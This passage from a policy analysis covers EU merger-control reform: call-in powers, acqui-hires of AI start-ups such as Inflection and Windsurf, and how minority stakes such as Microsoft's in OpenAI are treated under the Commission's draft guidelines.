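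Spain and Portugal set thresholds by market share, which depends on how one defines the market. Vanderlande, a maker of baggage handling systems, completed most of its €300 million purchase of Siemens Logistics in May 2025 but didn't notify the deal in the two countries until March 2026. Portugal then asked the Commission to review it, with support from Spain and Italy. Beumer, a German competitor, had lobbied for such a referral. The Commission refused because the companies had completed the deal more than a year earlier, but the Spanish and Portuguese reviews continued.

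Competition authorities can also use the law on abuse of dominance. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by Towercast, a French broadcasting company, about a rival's purchase of a competitor. It held that a national authority may examine a completed merger as a possible abuse if it did not have to be notified. The buyer must already have been dominant, and the authority can only undo or punish the deal after it has closed. In November 2025 the French authority imposed the first fine of this kind, on the medical booking company Doctolib for buying a competitor, Mon Docteur, seven years earlier. The fine for the purchase was €50,000, which would not deter many buyers, though the authority kept it low because the law had been unclear at the time.

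Belgium has gone further and applied the law on anticompetitive agreements, which does not require dominance. The flour company Dossche Mills had only 25–35% of the market when the Belgian authority investigated its plan to buy a competitor's artisanal flour business. The companies abandoned the deal, so no court ruled on this use of the law.

The Digital Markets Act gives regulators information about deals but no new power to stop them. Under Article 14, gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, even those below every threshold, and the Commission must pass the information to the member states. A national authority can then decide whether to call in the deal. The duty applies only to designated gatekeepers, and only when the deal is a concentration. Nvidia was not a gatekeeper when it bought Run:ai, so it did not have to report the deal.

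### Should the Commission have its own call-in power?

A call-in power at EU level would let the Commission demand notification of a deal without waiting for a member state to refer it. The main argument for one is that turnover thresholds miss harmful deals. As evidence that they do, the European Competition Network cites deals that national authorities called in and then prohibited, including a Lithuanian merger in online ticket sales and an Icelandic one in medical imaging, both in 2021. These cases are good evidence for national powers, but they concerned local markets that a national authority can handle. There is much less evidence of harmful deals on a European scale. The Commission saw no problem with the Run:ai deal, and though it found Illumina's purchase of Grail harmful, the courts never ruled on that finding. But nobody reviews most deals of this kind, so the lack of proven cases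 does not show that they are harmless.

Supporters also have to show that the existing tools leave a gap. Eighteen member states have no call-in power by the network's count, and six of those are not considering one. A national authority can protect competition only in its own territory. But a deal that affects the whole EU needs only one state to refer it, and Italy has shown it is willing to do so. Whether the gap is serious therefore depends largely on the Nvidia case. If call-in referrals are unlawful, several authorities could end up reviewing the same deal at different times. Geoffrey Gray, a member of the Irish competition authority, called this prospect a "huge headache" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be ‘huge headache’ for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Even if the Commission wins, it would be odd for the review of global technology deals to depend on which national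 authority takes an interest.

The hardest claim to establish is that the benefits of an EU call-in power would outweigh the uncertainty it creates. Suppose the power prevented three harmful deals a year and saved consumers €100 million on each. If 500 other buyers each lost €600,000 to legal fees and delay because the Commission might call in their deals, those losses would cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, but the real costs would also fall mostly on companies that never hear from the Commission. Practitioners already complain that national call-in powers have this effect. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) suggests that the spread of call-ins may matter more to merging companies than the new guidelines, because they can no longer be confident that a deal below the thresholds will escape review.

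Good design would reduce the burden on companies. The network recommends that authorities have a fixed period for calling in a deal, that they call in only deals likely to have a material effect on competition in their territory, and that companies be able to consult the authority or notify voluntarily. Governments can also raise the ordinary thresholds in exchange, as Ireland did. Czechia plans to do the same, according to the law firm Kinstellar (2026). Gray describes call-in powers as "pro-business" for this reason. A single EU power with one deadline could be easier for companies to deal with than twenty-one national ones, at least if a Commission review prevented national authorities from reviewing the same deal. It would be harder to justify if it were simply added to the national powers.

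### Positions on reform

Teresa Ribera took office as competition commissioner in December 2024 with instructions to address killer acquisitions. In a speech that month, she said that modernising merger policy would require rethinking existing tools, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Predictably Uncertain*. So far she has relied on the member states. She stressed the importance of their referrals when the Commission approved Nvidia's deal, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. In February 2026 the Commission backed Slovakia's plan for a call-in power, partly because the power would strengthen referrals (MLex's *Slovakia gets EU endorsement for merger call-in mechanism* (2026)).

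Many governments support this approach. Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Norway obtained permission to back the Commission against Nvidia (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*). The Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, intervened for Nvidia. National reform is uneven. Sweden's government proposed in February 2026 to broaden its call-in power, while Finland has no plans to legislate during the current parliament, according to the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius.

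The European Parliament's *Competition policy* resolution on 2024 noted that turnover thresholds alone may not catch every deal that needs review. Parliament's working group on competition called for more national call-in powers. Martijn Snoep, the head of the Dutch competition authority, supported that call and singled out AI as a sector where buyers can remove future European competitors early (*Contribution of Martijn Snoep to the European Parliament’s working group*). Both were asking member states to act, which is a more modest request than giving the Commission a new power.

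The Commission has not proposed an EU call-in power or new thresholds. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks that if the Commission loses to Nvidia, Ribera will have to propose legislation or leave most of these deals to national authorities. Legislation could be slow. The Council can revise the thresholds and criteria of the alternative turnover test by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission, and it might be able to add a deal-value criterion this way. A discretionary call-in power would be a larger change to the Regulation, and all 27 governments would probably have to agree to it.

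## Acqui-hires and minority stakes in AI companies

A company can gain access to an AI start-up's researchers and technology without buying the start-up. It can hire the team and license the technology, or take a minority stake and sign a commercial agreement. Such deals may not be concentrations, which would put them outside the Merger Regulation. National call-in powers do little to close this gap because they relax the size requirements but generally still apply only to mergers.

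### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection was an American start-up with its own AI model and a chatbot, Pi, that offered emotional support and advice. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's three co-founders. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) puts the price at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection stayed independent but moved into a different business.

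The deal fell below the EU thresholds, and the companies did not notify it in any member state. In July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. One request came from the Dutch competition authority (ACM), which feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, according to ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*. After the Illumina judgment in September, all seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission ended the procedure without a decision.

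The European Commission (2024) still published its view that the deal was a concentration. It reasoned that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced on the same day that it was moving to another activity. Microsoft replied that hiring talent promotes competition and is not a merger, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). Because the Commission took no decision, Microsoft had nothing to challenge in court, and judges could not settle the disagreement.

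Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined the contracts and agreed with the Commission. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring and the licence together as a de facto takeover. The price exceeded Germany's €400 million deal-value threshold, but the authority had no power to review the deal either, because Pi had too few German users for Inflection to have substantial operations in the country.

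Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* notes that the UK authority did review the deal and dismissed concerns about a substantial loss of competition. The case is therefore good evidence of a gap in jurisdiction but weak evidence that the gap let a harmful deal through.

### When a team counts as a business

The Commission explains what counts as a concentration in its Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, a separate document from the merger guidelines. Buying assets counts if they make up all or part of a business with a market presence and its own turnover. A licence alone counts only if it is exclusive in at least some territory and transfers the activity that earns the turnover.

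Microsoft's licence was not exclusive, so it would not have been enough without Inflection's staff. But once most of the staff had left, Inflection could not keep competing with the technology it had licensed to Microsoft, which now had both that technology and the people who knew how to develop it.

The turnover requirement is hard to apply to research teams, which often sell nothing. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) explains that authorities normally look at the turnover of the business unit that the assets represent. In Inflection's case, the German authority presumably used the whole company's turnover because it had concluded that the staff and contracts were the company's entire competitive potential. That approach would not work for a team that leaves a large company before finishing its product, since the team has no sales.

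Later deals left more of the start-up behind. Haekens gives these details:

| Deal | Who moved | Reported payment | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Co-founders and two-thirds of staff | $25 million in licence fees, and at least $330 million in total | Four employees by August 2025 |
| Google and Character AI, August 2024 | Both founders and 30 of 130 staff | $2.7 billion | An employee-owned company that no longer develops its own models |
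| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Chief executive and a few top researchers | $14 billion for a 49% stake | An active company that cut 200 jobs the next month |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Founders and core technology team | $2.4 billion | About 250 staff, whose company another AI start-up, Cognition, then bought |

Adept looks most like Inflection. The Commission's reasoning is much harder to apply to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, because Windsurf still had a product and customers when Cognition bought it. Google and Cognition could hardly both have taken over the same market position. The part of the business that Google arguably acquired consisted of researchers and had no obvious turnover.

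Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq raises the same difficulty. In a letter to the US competition authorities, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal described how Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its co-founder and chief executive. Groq kept its cloud computing service. There is little reason to call the deal a takeover if Groq also remains a serious chip designer, but it will look more like the Inflection deal if Groq stops designing chips. It may take a year or more to find out which happens.

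A buyer can therefore reduce the risk of review by leaving a working business behind. That is sometimes good for competition, as when Cognition took over Windsurf's product. But the business may decline slowly without the people who built it.

### What officials have said since

In 2024 Vestager said the Commission could act if acqui-hires became a trend and it suspected companies of circumventing the merger rules, according to The Logic. A year later Olivier Guersent, the outgoing head of the Commission's competition department, said these deals might soon come under scrutiny (Foo, 2025, *Big Tech's acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says*). He wanted authorities to treat a workforce as an asset rather than as a series of individual hires, PYMNTS reported. His view is close to the reasoning in the Inflection case. Ribera has also called for more scrutiny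 (AllMind, *Big Tech Acqui-Hire Flurry Needs More Scrutiny, EU's Ribera Says*).

The Commission hears about some of these deals through the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers reported 36 acquisitions under the Act in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and the Commission remarked on the number of AI deals and on the hiring of start-up staff (Boyce, 2026, *Rise in Big Tech deal submissions shows prevalence of AI transactions*). Microsoft had reported the Inflection deal under the Act while denying that it was a concentration, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval*. Other gatekeepers that take the same view of their deals might decide not to report them.

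Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, proposed lowering the deal-value threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential or future operations in the country, as Noerr reports. Only the second change could have brought the Inflection deal under review, because the deal already exceeded the existing threshold. That change would also require companies to predict where a start-up will do business, which is much harder than looking up its sales.

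Authorities could also use the law on abuse of dominance, which applies whether or not a deal is a merger. Wolters Kluwer sees it as a potentially important tool against acqui-hires. It applies only to dominant buyers, so Nvidia would be a more plausible target than Microsoft, given the Commission's view of Nvidia's position in data-centre chips. An authority would still have to show that the Groq deal was abusive.

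The Commission could clarify its position on acqui-hires without legislation by revising the Jurisdictional Notice. The merger guidelines are the wrong place to do this because they cover only how the Commission assesses a deal. The Commission's announcement of the final guidelines, as EUbusiness reproduced it, mentions neither acqui-hires nor minority stakes.

### How the guidelines treat talent

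The April draft shows how the European Commission would assess an acqui-hire that it had the power to review. The draft treats skilled workers as a source of benefits, as part of a company's capacity to innovate, and as people whom a merger can harm.

A merger may help a company innovate by giving it faster access to scarce talent. An intact team can be worth more than the same number of separate recruits, because its members already know how to work together. But in an industry where companies regularly hire whole teams, the buyer may find it difficult to show that this benefit depends on a merger.

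The draft also counts "pools of skilled workers" among a firm's innovation capabilities. As with laboratories and patents, the test is whether enough comparable competitors would remain after the deal. Relevant evidence includes the teams' size and experience, their research budgets and their record of bringing innovations to market. A small laboratory can have outsized importance if it has rare skills or a history of disruptive ideas.

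Under this approach, the Commission would probably have cleared the Inflection deal. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and Microsoft's Copilot were already on the market, so the innovation shield alone would not have been enough to clear the deal. But several other companies were developing AI models and chatbots, some with far larger research teams than Inflection's. Nvidia's deal with Groq would raise more serious concerns, because far fewer companies can design advanced AI chips and Nvidia was already the leading supplier.

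The third part of the draft's treatment concerns labour markets and is new, according to The Global Legal Post. When two employers merge, specialised workers may have fewer employers to choose from, and the merged company may be able to pay them less or offer worse conditions. The risk is greater if few other employers need their skills, and smaller if they have effective collective bargaining. Haekens cites an economic model by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke in which a company buys a start-up partly to remove a competing employer and hold down wages.

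This theory does not fit the AI deals of 2024 and 2025 very well, since large companies were bidding enormous sums for leading researchers. It may fit better if only a few companies can afford to train advanced models and they buy up the smaller employers. The Commission would consider only harm from weaker competition for workers, so it would not count the uncertainty among the Windsurf staff whom Google did not hire, or the job cuts at Scale AI if they were simply a restructuring.

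### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019 and several billion more in 2023. The Commission looked into whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Vestager announced in June 2024 that it had not, so the Commission never assessed whether the investments harmed competition.

German law has a wider definition of a merger, which includes gaining "material competitive influence" over another company. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Microsoft had such influence over OpenAI by 2021 at the latest, and perhaps as early as 2019. But OpenAI had no substantial activities in Germany until 2023, so Microsoft gained its influence too early for a review. The authority did not find that Microsoft's new investment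 had deepened that influence, but said it would look again if the influence grew.

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the board, so the stake did not by itself give Microsoft control. Even Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would be a concentration only if it gave Meta control.

In 2014 the Commission proposed extending merger control to some minority stakes that create a significant link between competitors. It later dropped the idea, partly because of concerns about the burden on companies. Any similar reform would still require amending the Regulation.

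### When an existing stake counts

A minority stake can still affect the review of a different deal. Suppose a cloud computing company owns 27% of an AI developer, Alder, without controlling it, and then buys all of Alder's competitor Birch. The Commission could not review the purchase of the Alder stake, but it can review the purchase of Birch if the companies meet the turnover thresholds or a member state makes a valid referral. In that review, it can consider the Alder stake.

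The stake matters because the cloud company would lose less when customers leave Birch for Alder. Imagine that Birch raises its prices and customers who spend €100 million a year leave, costing it €50 million in profit. Half of their spending goes to Alder, which earns €25 million in profit on it. How much of Birch's loss the cloud company recovers depends on its links with Alder:

| Link with Alder | Amount recovered | Share of Birch's lost profit |
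| --- | --- | --- |
| None | €0 | 0% |
| 4% stake | €1 million | 2% |
| 27% stake | €6.75 million | 13.5% |
| 27% stake and 20% of Alder's revenue | €14.05 million | 28% |

In the last row, Alder pays the cloud company €10 million of its new revenue and keeps €15 million in profit. The cloud company's 27% of that profit is worth €4.05 million. It recovers still more if Alder also rents computing power from it. The cloud company therefore has less to lose from raising Birch's prices.

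The April draft takes much the same approach. The Commission considers the size of the stake, the rights attached to it and how much the holder has influenced the company in the past. Board seats or access to confidential information make harm more likely, but a large enough stake can be a problem without them. The Commission does not normally treat a stake below 5% as a concern unless the holder has additional rights or links.

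The Commission can also take into account commercial agreements between one of the merging firms and a competitor. The draft mentions licences, distribution agreements and various forms of cooperation. If an agreement removes most of the competition between them, as revenue sharing may do, the Commission can add their market shares together. In the example, it could then treat Alder and Birch almost as one company. It may also consider whether the same investors own stakes in several competitors.

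The Commission has already applied this kind of reasoning outside AI. When the technology investor Prosus bought the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway in 2025, it held about 27% of a competitor, Delivery Hero. The Commission required Prosus to reduce that stake and accept limits on its voting and information rights, according to The Global Legal Post.

The Commission's power to review the deals depends heavily on their order. If the cloud company bought Birch first and the 27% stake in Alder afterwards, it would end up with the same holdings and incentives. But the Commission could not consider the Alder stake when it reviewed the Birch deal, unless the two purchases were linked, and it could not review the later purchase as a merger.

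### The case for tighter review

Critics argue that large companies use acqui-hires to gain the benefits of a takeover without the scrutiny. According to Haekens, people involved in some of the deals told the New York Times that avoiding regulators was one of the aims. She also argues that the deals concentrate talent in a few companies and remove future competitors. SOMO's *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* found a lack of scrutiny in ordinary takeovers too. It reports that five large technology companies bought at least 191 businesses between 2019 and 2025 and did not notify the Commission of 184 of those deals.

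The Commission sees few of these deals, but that doesn't establish that it should see more. The same Dutch research organisation, SOMO, found that five of the 25 companies bought in 2025 had partly or entirely stopped their services. Some buyers may have been closing down competitors, and others may have moved a useful feature into a larger product. It is hard to say whether consumers lost anything without knowing which of the five had competed with their buyers.

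Defenders of the deals reply that start-ups need a way to return money to investors, and that workers should be free to change jobs. Haekens partly agrees, because an acqui-hire can pay investors and keep the team employed without harming competition if the start-up would otherwise have gone into liquidation. Character AI, for instance, could not afford to keep training its own models. Inflection's investors got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money, although the company was last valued at $4 billion and Microsoft paid only $650 million. The low price may mean that Inflection was struggling, or that buyers who would have paid more expected regulators to block a full takeover.

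The effect on future investment is also uncertain. Investors may put more money into start-ups if they know a large company might pay for the team. But they often back a start-up because they trust its founders, and Haekens warns that they may become more reluctant to invest if founders can leave at any time. Employees who stay behind can also lose out, as many at Windsurf feared they would.

Authorities could review some acqui-hires and still protect workers' freedom to move. An employer that recruits a few engineers does not usually pay their old company hundreds of millions of dollars for a licence and a promise not to sue. Authorities could concentrate on deals that combine such payments with the departure of most of a research team, and leave ordinary recruitment alone. Cases like Windsurf, where only the key people leave and the rest of the company finds another buyer, would be harder.
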